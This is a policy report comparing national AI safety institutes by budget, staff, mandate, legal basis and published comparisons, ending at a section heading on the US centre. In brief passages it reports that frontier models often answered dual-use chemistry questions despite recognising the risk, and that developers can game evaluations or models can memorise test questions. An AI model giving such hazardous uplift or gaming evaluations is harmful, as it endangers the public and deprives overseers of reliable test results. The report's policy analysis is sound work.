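# How national AI safety institutes compare in budget, mandate and output

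## What national AI safety institutes are

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body with technical staff or funds whose job includes studying or testing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two in November 2023. By December 2026 at least seven more countries and the European Union had founded or announced one. Most are units inside a ministry, a standards agency or a research organisation. Some test AI models, some write guidance or fund outside research, and the EU's body also enforces a law. Several have dropped the word "safety" from their names, but "AI safety institute" remains the usual term.

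### Frontier models and evaluations

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data how to perform tasks, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most frontier models are large language models, which write text and code on request and increasingly use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own.

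The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK institute, compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. On cyber tasks, recent open-weight models did about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. At least in that field, a government therefore has less than a year to learn what a dangerous capability looks like before it spreads.

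An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers pick a risk, such as the model helping someone make chemical weapons, and write questions or tasks to test for it. They score the model's results against an expert's answers or what people achieve on the same tasks. They may leave the model's safeguards on to see whether it refuses harmful requests, or switch them off to see what it could do for someone who bypassed them. Interpreting the score is often the hardest part.

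A recent example is DualChem, a benchmark covered in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale AI, which builds testing infrastructure, developed it with the US centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It consists of 600 chemistry questions, on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, that experts chose and PhD-level reviewers checked. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same procedure could yield a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best reaching about 67%. The models often recognised a question as dual-use and answered it anyway, and whether they answered did not depend on how the risk compared with the benefit.

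Scale's researchers wanted to know how much "uplift" a novice could get, meaning help beyond what the person already knows. A set of questions measures uplift only indirectly, because it tests the model's answers and not what a beginner could do with them in a laboratory. A score of 67% therefore does not establish how dangerous a model is.

Developers also evaluate their own models, and the simplest reason governments wanted their own testers is independence. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister in 2023, argued that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". Governments also know things about weapons and attacks that companies do not. In a ministerial statement to Parliament about the UK institute's security work, the UK government named the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre among the institute's partners. The US government chose chemistry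 as the subject of DualChem.

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, gave FedScoop a more technical reason. He said models learn from widely distributed tests and then do well on them without being any more capable, so a government needs questions that no model has seen. Scale stands to gain from selling such tests, but the concern is still valid, because a model trained on the questions may just be repeating memorized answers.

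### How the institutes came about

The British government created a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, soon known as the Frontier AI Taskforce and led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. On 26 October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that it would become a permanent institute, which launched on 2 November at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute during the same summit and put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Japan set up its institute in February 2024.

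At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of such institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Several of them had no institute yet and were promising to set one up. Singapore gave the role to its Digital Trust Centre, a university centre dating from 2022, that same month. The European Commission also founded its AI Office that May. Canada and South Korea opened institutes in November 2024. India announced one on 30 January 2025, and France created its own the next day. Australia announced its institute on 25 November 2025, eighteen months after the Seoul summit.

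The network dates from November 2024, when the US Commerce and State departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco, according to NIST. The AI Security Institute lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Unlike the Seoul list, this one leaves out Germany and Italy and includes Kenya, which has given no details of an institute of its own. India has an institute but is not a member.

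In early December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator. In the press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government attributed the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, reported the change on 8 December as part of a trend. The UK institute and the US centre had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year.

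These differences between signing, joining and founding make even a simple count of institutes unreliable. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that ten other countries have set up bodies like the UK institute. They link to the British government's announcement of the Seoul agreement, which had ten signatories besides the UK, including the EU, so their figure seems to count promises to cooperate. The table below lists nine bodies besides the British one, including India's, although India was not part of the Seoul agreement.

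### Names, dates and hosts in December 2026

| Country | Current name | Former names | Founded | Host body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Frontier AI Taskforce (2023); AI Safety Institute (to February 2025) | 2 November 2023 | Cabinet Office |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | AI Safety Institute (to June 2025); Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (to autumn 2026) | November 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
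| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | None | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre (from June 2022) | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University |
| European Union | AI Office | None | May 2024 | European Commission (DG Connect) |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | None | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
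| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | None | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | None | Announced 30 January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, a government programme |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | None | 31 January 2025 | French government; the national metrology laboratory takes part |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | None | Announced 25 November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |

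The institutes' founding dates do not all mark the same kind of event. The British and Singaporean institutes inherited staff or work from a predecessor, while the Indian and Australian dates are when a minister announced the institute. Any calculation of an institute's output per year therefore depends on which kind of date is used.

Sources from autumn 2026 disagree about which part of government the UK institute belongs to. It used to be part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up in July 2026. The plan in the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) transferred responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates work across government. The changes were to take effect on 21 July where possible, according to *Antonia Romeo to lead new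 Office for the PM and Cabinet* (Markson, 2026).

The institute's own website was out of date. In October the description attached to its home page still called the AI Security Institute a directorate of DSIT. At the end of November a footer placing it in DSIT still appeared beneath de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), a letter from the institute's two directors. This looks like old standard text that nobody had changed. GOV.UK, the central government website, listed the institute as part of the Cabinet Office in mid-November. The institute and the Cabinet Office also issued a joint press release in October, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), with the Cabinet Office as lead publisher. The Cabinet Office is therefore the right entry, and figures for the institute's spending will probably have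 to come from two departments' accounts.

Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which includes Downing Street and the core of the Cabinet Office. The government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* assigns a new AI Taskforce to that office and the institute to the Cabinet Office, though some accounts place the institute in the new office. The new taskforce is separate from the 2023 body with a similar name.

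The US centre has changed its name twice but stayed within NIST. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the first change on 3 June 2025, as MeriTalk reported, and NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that the centre would continue to operate within the agency. The second change followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Donald Trump told federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being. Reuters used the centre's new name on 12 October in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

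An institute's work may or may not change when its name does. When the British government renamed its institute in February 2025, it tied the change to risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and added a team on criminal misuse. The second American renaming seems to have changed mainly the wording. In 2025 NIST gave the centre the task of "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats that phrase with "SI" in place of "AI".

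The old names are also still in use. NIST still lists a 2026 assessment of a Chinese model under the acronym CAISI, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some agencies were still writing "AI". A search for the US centre's work has to cover AISI, CAISI and CAISSI, and searching for AISI also brings up the British, Japanese and Korean institutes.

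### What people compare, and why

This report sorts evidence about an institute into four categories: inputs, access, outputs and outcomes. Inputs are the institute's resources, such as money, staff and computing power. Access is which models AI developers let it examine, how early, and in how much depth. Outputs are what it produces, such as evaluations, software tools, guidelines, papers and grants. Outcomes are changes that result from its outputs, such as a developer fixing a flaw that the institute found.

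Inputs, outputs and outcomes are easy to confuse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the UK institute highly effective because it identified dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, safety non-profits around the world adopted its evaluation tools, and it drew skilled people into government at lower pay than they could earn in industry. The vulnerabilities it identified are outputs, and they lead to outcomes only when developers fix them. The adoption of its tools is an early outcome, since it does not show what the non-profits found with them. The recruits are an input. All three may be to the institute's credit, but adding them up and comparing the total with another country's would mean very little.

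People compare the institutes for three purposes, each of which requires different data. One is to argue for resources. A legislator who thinks the national institute is too small needs budgets and staff numbers that cover the same year and the same range of work at each institute. An estimate of what the work costs would also help, since a larger budget abroad does not show that the one at home is too small.

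Another reason to compare institutes is to judge their performance. This means weighing an institute's outputs, and its outcomes where anyone has traced them, against its inputs, its access and the job its government gave it. A simple count of publications would mostly measure age, since the UK institute had been running for two years before Australia announced its own.

The third purpose is to choose a design for a new institute. Kenya, which is in the network but has not described an institute, would need to know which part of government hosts each body, what powers it has, how it gets access to models, and how well each arrangement has worked. It would learn little from a ranking by budget.

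In October 2026 Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials of the US centre to the White House. An official there blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. FedScoop still placed the centre at NIST on 28 October. The British institute had moved to the Cabinet Office three months before the Reuters report. The British government's stated reason was the urgency of spreading AI through the public sector, which has little to do with testing models, so the two cases don't clearly show that such institutes work better close to the head of government. A government choosing a host would need to know how each move changed the institutes' work, and by December 2026 it was too early to tell.

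## Published comparisons and what they found

Three think-tank studies from September and October 2024 supplied many of the categories and figures that people still use to compare the institutes. The oldest institute was then less than a year old, and some members of the network had not decided whether to found one. Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 have more evidence, but most compare other things, such as how well countries are prepared for AI risks or what policy documents contain, so they add to the 2024 studies without replacing them.

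### The "first wave"

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) examined seven bodies, in the UK, the US, Japan, the EU, Singapore, Canada and France, and called the first three the "first wave". Researchers were still using this classification in June 2026. All three were technical institutions inside government, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy in general, and no power to regulate. Araujo, Fort and Guest also thought it an advantage that these institutes were small, full of experts and free of complicated procedures.

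The comparison identified three core functions: research, standards and cooperation. Research meant technical work on making advanced AI safer, such as the UK institute's study of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Work on standards ranged from Japan's examination of evaluation methods to American plans to influence international standards. Cooperation covered the AI summits, agreements between institutes and a scientific report commissioned by 30 jurisdictions. Evaluations were part of all three functions, because research produces the tests, standards specify how to run them, and institutes can exchange the results.

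The criteria summarise what three young institutes had in common, which was mainly what their governments intended them to do. For evaluations, supposedly the core of the institute model, the authors could list the dangers that the UK institute had tested AI models for, but they quoted only plans for the US and a description of the institute's role for Japan. They acknowledged that only the UK had published significant evaluation work.

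The authors left the other four bodies out of the first wave for different reasons. The EU's AI Office started at about the same time but regulates the whole European AI market. Singapore had given the job to an existing centre, and Canada had announced an institute without saying much about it, so the authors called both "potentially similar" pending more information. France seemed to be putting innovation ahead of safety, which they thought might start a second wave that would also appeal to developing countries. They did not count China's AI Safety Network as an institute because they found little government involvement in it.

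Alex Petropoulos went further in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a brief from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, and argued that the AI Office is not an AI safety institute. Petropoulos combined desk research with interviews of institute staff and other researchers, and covered in detail the same bodies except Canada's. The AI Office had the widest scope and was the only one with regulatory powers, and the European Commission had given it the duties of a safety institute after designing it for something else. Petropoulos suggested leaving it to enforce the law and giving the scientific work to a new body.

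The brief supports this argument by counting the days since each body announced its senior leadership. The British taskforce published its first progress report after 81 days and the US institute hired a head of AI safety after 74, but after 104 days the AI Office had neither a chief scientist nor a head for its safety unit. The US institute took more than five months if counted from its own announcement in November 2023, though the EU still comes last, according to the brief. A few months' delay in hiring is weak evidence that a regulator cannot also run evaluations.

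Araujo and colleagues also collected criticisms of the first-wave model. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that developers can game evaluations and that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in actual use. They also thought the tests did too little to assess bias and fairness. Other critics, especially American interest groups, thought that a focus on safety would hold back innovation. Some feared that the institutes would duplicate the work of standards organisations, or each other's work as more countries ran the same general tests. Others worried that institutes would be lenient with companies they depend on for voluntary access to models, or that voluntary cooperation would weaken the case for regulation.

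The authors proposed that institutes specialise to reduce duplication. Japan, for example, could concentrate on the governance of computing power because of its role in the chip supply chain. They also raised the possibility of regional institutes, and *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) later proposed one for Africa that would test locally developed models. If institutes do specialise, comparing them as though they should all do the same work becomes less useful.

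### Money and staff in the 2024 studies

In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, looked at all ten members of the network a month before their first meeting. The report relies on public documents and private conversations with officials. It puts most annual budgets at around $10 million and most established institutes at 20 to 30 staff. The main exception was the UK institute, which had about £50 million ($65 million) a year according to CSIS's sources. The safety unit of the EU's AI Office, the part most like an institute, was likely to have about 50 people.

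CSIS also sorted the members' work into nine functions. Most members planned to focus on seven of them: research, developing evaluation tools, testing AI systems, publishing guidelines, disseminating research, forming consortia of experts and promoting guidelines abroad. The other two were investigating breaches of domestic rules, which only the EU did, and encouraging innovation. CSIS concluded that the members were similar enough in funding, size and functions to have a strong basis for cooperation.

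The Centre for Future Generations reached almost the opposite conclusion about money, reporting wide disparities that might affect how much influence each institute had. Both accounts put the UK far ahead, but CSIS treated it as an exception to a general pattern. The centre contrasted the UK's initial £100 million with the US institute's one-year budget of $10 million. At CSIS's exchange rate, the UK figure is thirteen times the American one, but this compares a starting sum with a yearly budget. CSIS's annual budget for the UK gives a ratio of six and a half.

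Canada's C$50 million figure has the same problem. The centre reported it as five years of funding from the 2024 federal budget, CSIS noted that the government had not specified a period, and Araujo and colleagues listed the amount without giving one. A reader who took it for an annual budget would rank Canada second only to the UK. Spread over five years, it is about US$7 million a year, less than CSIS's figure for a typical institute.

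Some of these studies rely on others, so their agreement is not always independent confirmation. Araujo and colleagues took all their funding figures except Canada's from the Centre for Future Generations. The centre based its list of roles on a forthcoming publication by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, apparently the first-wave paper, and Petropoulos gave feedback on that paper. Only CSIS seems to have gathered its budget figures separately, and outsiders cannot check what officials told it in private.

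None of the three studies measured results. Petropoulos wrote that outcomes were hard to assess while the network was still new. The closest the brief comes to a judgement of quality is an anecdote that some AI companies said they had chosen to work with the UK institute because it did the best work, not because it was first.

### Which findings later events overturned

Of the criteria that defined the first wave, "safety-focused" is now the least accurate. Two of the three institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, and the US centre's task now includes harnessing commercial AI. Araujo and colleagues had expected France and developing countries to emphasise innovation, but a member of their first wave did so instead. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, still calls the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave", but in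 the past tense, which is probably the right way to use the term now.

Their observation that only high-income countries had set up institutes was true until January 2025, when India announced one. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, a preview of a longer report by the American non-profit All Tech Is Human, then described a second wave that included India, Canada, Germany, Brazil and Israel. This was partly a forecast, and Germany, Brazil and Israel were still not members of the network in December 2026.

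Araujo and colleagues also wrote that Japan's institute had explicitly ruled out research and development, but the Centre for Future Generations described the institute's role as research and development. By April 2026 the institute's staff were publishing research, including a comparison of policy documents, discussed below.

The similarity in size that CSIS reported did not last either. By August 2026, the UK institute was advertising more than 100 technical staff, according to an essay on veda.ng (2026), a commentator's website. CSIS had also pointed to a request to Congress for an extra $47.7 million for the US institute and related work, which would have raised the network's average considerably, but US appropriations stayed at around the old level. CSIS wanted the US to lead the network, but the UK now coordinates it. The Centre for Future Generations had predicted that the UK would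 probably stay ahead.

According to the veda.ng essay, the EU's AI Office was still the only one of these bodies in August 2026 that could restrict a model's release or fine its developer.

### Comparisons of countries and documents since 2025

The broadest recent comparison is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and the project's two leaders come from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge. The writing group used public information up to 31 August 2026 to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries, including all nine that have founded or announced an institute. The report leaves out Kenya and does not assess the EU separately, though EU regulations count towards the results for France, Germany and Italy.

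The questions belong to 22 indicators in six areas. Each country receives a tier for each indicator, from S (the highest) down to D, depending on which key facts are present. The writing group published no overall scores and warned against reading the results as a ranking. For institutions and organisation, 51% of ratings were in the top two tiers, compared with 34% for technical safety and evaluation and 27% for accountability. Fewer than 40% of countries reached the top two tiers for adversarial testing and safety audits, and about a quarter did for reporting incidents. This suggests governments find it easier to set up bodies and issue rules than to build the capacity to test AI systems.

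It is much less informative about the institutes. One of the 130 questions is whether a country has a national AI safety institute or an equivalent, and the answer rarely matters much. The question belongs to an indicator for coordination and regulation. A country without an institute can reach the second-highest tier on that indicator if it has a coordinating body, a regulator and some published guidance, while a country with an institute but none of these reaches only the second-lowest. Another question asks whether the country has dedicated funding for AI governance, including money for its institute, and any amount counts as a yes.

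The assessment scores countries, so it also credits work by companies and universities. One question is whether developers abroad have adopted a country's safety tests or datasets, which the writing group checked in the documents that developers publish with their models. Adoption is a real outcome, and a similar measure would work for individual institutes, but a "yes" does not show who made the test. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, so governments that publish little will look less prepared than they are.

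*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) uses an even simpler version of this method. Its table marks whether each jurisdiction has an AI governance institute, alongside measures such as labels for AI-generated content. This is enough to support the paper's argument that governments could do much more to gather evidence about AI, but it does not distinguish an institute that has tested dozens of models from one that has just hired a director.

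In the Japanese study, *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) tested whether language models could compare policy documents. They paired the UK institute's research agenda with each of nine other documents, including two White House policies, South Korea's AI law, a French strategic review and a report by their own institute. For each pair, five models separately summarised what the documents contained on 15 activities, such as evaluations, data quality and international cooperation, then scored their similarity from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical).

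The British agenda was closest to the other documents on building up the science of AI safety and on international cooperation, and furthest from them on ways to identify AI-generated content. But the scores depended heavily on which model produced them. Three AI safety researchers who scored the two American pairs by hand mostly agreed with one another, while the models' scores differed from theirs by one to two points on average. The authors recommend using the method to draft comparisons for people to check.

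The agreement between the human scorers is limited evidence that their scores were accurate, because they worked from model-written summaries and lists of activities extracted by ChatGPT. The study did not test the extraction. If ChatGPT missed an activity, all the scorers would have missed it too. Low similarity between documents may also reflect their type more than any difference in policy, since a research agenda describes what an institute wants to study, while a law creates obligations for other people. Only three of the ten documents came from an institute or its research programme.

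*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is one of the few works to judge an institute. It rates the UK institute as adequate on accountability because the institute publishes its evaluations and its testing software, Inspect. It rates the institute as failing on "corrigibility", roughly whether anyone can force a correction, because Parliament had passed no law to make evaluations mandatory. The second rating reflects British legislation, and most other institutes would fail for the same reason.

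The same paper describes the network's coordinating role as increasingly nominal because the US had withdrawn from joint testing. That looks overstated, since NIST published the network's agreed practices for automated evaluations in February 2026, and the veda.ng essay mentions a joint British and American note in July 2026 about a Chinese model.

That essay states no method, but its questions are better than those in most of the formal studies: how many technical staff an institute has on its payroll this quarter, how much cash it received this financial year, and whether the law lets it restrict a model. It also points out where figures are missing. South Korea, for instance, has announced very large sums for AI in general, which people can easily mistake for its institute's budget.

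### How £100 million lost its dates

The figure given for the UK institute's funding changed as writers copied it from each other. In April 2023 the British government announced an "initial £100 million" for the taskforce that later became the institute. In its main text, the Centre for Future Generations reported initial funding of over £100 million and a commitment to keep annual funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030. Its summary table shortened this to £100 million, with funding secured until 2030. Araujo and colleagues, citing the centre, wrote "£100 million until 2030".

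By then, a starting sum and a yearly budget were being presented as what looks like a total for the decade. A total of £100 million over the seven years to spring 2030 would be about £14 million a year, but CSIS's sources put the actual budget at about £50 million a year. At that rate, the institute would receive £300 million between 2024/25 and 2029/30, on top of whatever it had already spent.

Later comparisons left out the years that the budgets cover. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, states that the UK's £100 million greatly exceeded what the EU and the US gave their own bodies, but doesn't say how many years it covers. After Australia announced its institute, hey.paris, an Australian commentary site, called the government's $29.9 million "a fraction" of the UK's £100 million, without giving a period for either amount. If the two sums cover different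 numbers of years, the comparison could greatly overstate or understate the gap.

Although it insists that a name is not a budget, the veda.ng essay repeats the faulty figure and attributes it to a new source. It credits CSIS with reporting both £50 million a year and "a £100 million envelope through 2030", but the text of the CSIS study contains only the first. Later, the essay correctly separates the initial £100 million from the annual funding, which the government had promised through the decade, subject to review. Anyone reusing one of these numbers should take the amount, period and any conditions from the government document.

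### What the studies have measured

In the table below, "figures" means numbers for at least several bodies, "yes/no" means a record of whether something exists, and "described" means prose or examples only. The World Internet Conference's entries apply to whole countries.

Numbers would help most on access to models, because the descriptions seem to conflict. In 2024 the US institute's director said that all the leading developers had committed to working with it on tests. *Signals in the Noise* says that the UK institute has had greater access before release than any other independent body. Both could be true, since developers may have committed to tests that were not completed, but none of these comparisons counts the models that each institute examined before release.

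| Study | What it compared | Budget | Staff | Powers | Access | Outputs | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Six bodies | Figures | Described | Described | Described | Described | Not covered |
| Araujo and colleagues | Seven bodies | Figures, mostly borrowed | Described | Described | Described | Described | Not covered |
| CSIS | Ten network members | Figures | Figures | Described | Described | Described | Not covered |
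| Semitsu and colleagues | Ten policy documents | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| veda.ng | Eight main bodies | Figures | Figures for three | Described | Described | Described | Described |
| World Internet Conference | 24 countries | Yes/no | Not covered | Yes/no | Not covered | Yes/no | Yes/no, for adoption of tests abroad |

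## Sorting the institutes by mandate

Mandates determine whether two institutes are supposed to do the same work, and whether the EU's AI Office counts as an AI safety institute at all. Any comparison of budgets or output should start with the mandates, because a budget gap means little if one institute has twice as many responsibilities as the other.

### How to read a mandate

The best starting point is the text that governs the institute now. It may be a statute, an order from a president or cabinet, or a minister's decision, which is often published only as a policy paper or press release. A statute outranks an order, which outranks an announcement. Between texts of equal rank, the later one is the better source, and its date is worth recording. An institute's own "about" page is a useful check, but its staff can rewrite it without notice.

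Then sort the tasks in that text into six functions:

- **Testing models:** running evaluations on particular AI models.
- **Research:** scientific work on AI risks, including work on how to test for them.
- **Guidance and standards:** writing advice or technical rules that others can choose to follow.
- **Grants to others:** paying outside researchers.
- **International work:** dealing with foreign institutes, governments and standards bodies.
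- **Enforcement:** checking whether companies obey a law and penalising those that don't.

The three functions that Araujo and colleagues used do not distinguish between running a test and studying how to run one. CSIS used nine functions, but nearly all members of the network share most of them, so they do little to distinguish the institutes. Neither scheme has a category for grants.

This section classes each function as required, permitted or absent for each institute. A function is required if the government has told the institute to do it, usually with "will" or "shall". It is permitted if the text uses "may" or "could", or describes a task broadly enough to include it. Otherwise it is absent, though not necessarily forbidden.

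A "required" task is less secure when no statute requires it, because a minister who has told an institute to test models can tell it to stop, without a vote and sometimes without an announcement. The record should therefore include the institute's legal basis, its host body, and whether it has any power to compel, such as making a company hand over a model or delay a release.

### The mandates of nine bodies

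**United Kingdom.** *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding policy paper that the technology secretary presented to Parliament for the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out three core functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, carrying out basic safety research, and exchanging information with other governments, companies and the public. It lists best practices and support for outside research only as possible activities. The department states that the institute is "not a regulator", that it has no responsibility for release decisions, and that its evaluations do not certify any system as safe. The institute relies on companies to let it examine their models.

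**United States.** The NIST website lists six tasks in the centre's current mandate. The centre develops guidelines and helps industry write voluntary standards. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It assesses American and adversary systems and the state of international competition, looks for backdoors in adversaries' systems, and coordinates testing with other agencies. Finally, it represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology. The British and American institutes therefore both score "required" for international work, but the British one was told to share its findings and the American one to resist foreign rules, so the original wording is worth keeping next to the score.

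Japan's government set up its institute by decision, not by statute, and put it in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, with many ministries taking part. Its main tasks are to survey AI safety, examine evaluation methods, help develop standards and work with foreign counterparts. The Centre for Future Generations described the institute's evaluation work in 2024 as how to design and implement tests, which is closer to guidance than to testing. The institute cannot compel anyone, and Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI includes no fines.

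**Singapore.** The government gave the role to an existing university centre, so the institute's tasks partly continue older research. The Centre for Future Generations listed those tasks as testing, the safe design and deployment of models, and "content assurance" (making clear where AI-generated material comes from). The institute also gives the government scientific advice on AI policy. Much of Singapore's practical guidance comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the regulator that backs the centre, and from the AI Verify Foundation, which develops testing tools. Anyone comparing guidance should first decide whether to count those two bodies.

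**South Korea.** South Korea's institute is the only one of the eight with a basis in statute. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, permits the science minister to operate a safety institute and lists the work it must do: analysing risks; research on policy, evaluation methods, safety technology and standards; international cooperation; and support for the Act's safety requirements. Those requirements oblige developers of the largest systems to assess and reduce risks, but the ministry enforces them, not the institute. Despite its statutory basis, the institute has no more power over companies than the British and American institutes.

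**Canada.** The government launched the institute in November 2024 and divided its work between two organisations. The National Research Council, a federal research organisation, carries out projects that the government chooses. CIFAR, an independent research charity in Toronto, funds outside researchers through a separate programme. The innovation department hosts the institute. Canada is the clearest case of an institute whose mandate includes grants. These grants complicate any count of staff or papers, because a professor with CIFAR money is doing the institute's work but isn't on its payroll. No statute created the institute, and it has no enforcement powers.

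**France.** The government founded INESIA as a grouping of existing bodies, without creating a new legal entity. Its members are the national cyber-security agency (ANSSI), the computer science institute Inria, the national metrology laboratory (LNE) and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer it. INESIA studies risks to national security, evaluates models and supports the application of AI rules. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations described a planned evaluation centre run by Inria and the LNE, so these two members were already working together. INESIA itself cannot compel companies, although ANSSI has powers under cyber-security law.

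**European Union.** The Commission set up the AI Office by decision in January 2024, and the EU's AI Act then gave it much of its work. The office has had its full enforcement role over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Acting through the office, the Commission can demand documents and access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act permits the office to evaluate models but doesn't require it to test any particular one. The Centre for Future Generations warned that an enforcer might find it harder to win AI companies' trust. Trust matters less to the office because it can demand access, though it may get less informal help.

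**Australia.** In November 2025, ministers announced an institute that would monitor and test new AI systems, share information about risks and harms, and advise government and regulators. They also committed it to the international network. The institute is part of the industry department and was established by that ministerial decision. The national AI plan, released a week later, left enforcement to existing regulators.

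| Body | Testing | Research | Guidance and standards | Grants | International | Enforcement | Legal basis | Host | Can it compel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Required | Required | Permitted | Permitted | Required | Absent | Ministerial decision | Cabinet Office | No |
| US | Required | Required | Required | Absent | Required | Absent | Ministerial decision | NIST | No |
| Japan | Permitted | Permitted | Required | Absent | Required | Absent | Government decision | Information-technology Promotion Agency | No |
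| Singapore | Required | Required | Permitted | Absent | Required | Absent | Government decision | Nanyang Technological University | No |
| South Korea | Permitted | Required | Required | Absent | Required | Absent | Statute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | No |
| Canada | Permitted | Required | Permitted | Required | Required | Absent | Ministerial decision | Innovation department, with CIFAR | No |
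| France | Required | Required | Permitted | Absent | Required | Absent | Government decision | Joint steering by two government bodies | No |
| EU | Permitted | Permitted | Required | Permitted | Required | Required | Statute and Commission decision | European Commission | Yes |
| Australia | Required | Permitted | Required | Absent | Required | Absent | Ministerial decision | Industry department | No |

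Some of these entries are judgement calls. The announcements for Canada and Australia are short, so another reader could reasonably change a "permitted" to "absent". The enforcement column is much more certain, and it supports half of what the Centre for Future Generations argued in 2024. The AI Office is a different kind of body from the others, but it shares enough functions with them that leaving it out of every comparison would be a mistake.

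A "permitted" function can also become a large part of an institute's work. For example, the UK institute runs substantial grant programmes, although its founding paper hardly mentions paying outside researchers.

### Britain's turn to security

In a written statement to Parliament in February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK institute the AI Security Institute. He said the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. Other programmes in the department would handle bias.

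The UK institute's mandate has narrowed since 2023. The founding paper, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, listed four priorities for evaluations, including the effects of AI on society, such as biased outputs, systemic discrimination, psychological harm and damage to democracy. Kyle set aside much of that priority. He kept the two closest to security, misuse and weak safeguards, along with the possibility of losing control of AI systems. On loss of control, he cited the International AI Safety Report, a review by independent scientists, for the point that some risks might come from the models themselves.

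None of this changes the UK row in the table, because the institute still tested models, did research and worked with other countries, and still had no power over companies. A comparison based only on the six functions would not show the change, so it helps to note which risks a mandate covers as well. Otherwise someone could fault the UK institute for publishing little on bias after ministers had removed most of that subject from its mandate.

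The institute's work has since also widened to include preparing for emergencies, which goes beyond its three functions of 2023. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The government was also considering using a cyber-security bill already before Parliament to introduce rules on reporting AI incidents and near misses. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but the announcement gave the institute no new powers.

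### The US centre since 2025

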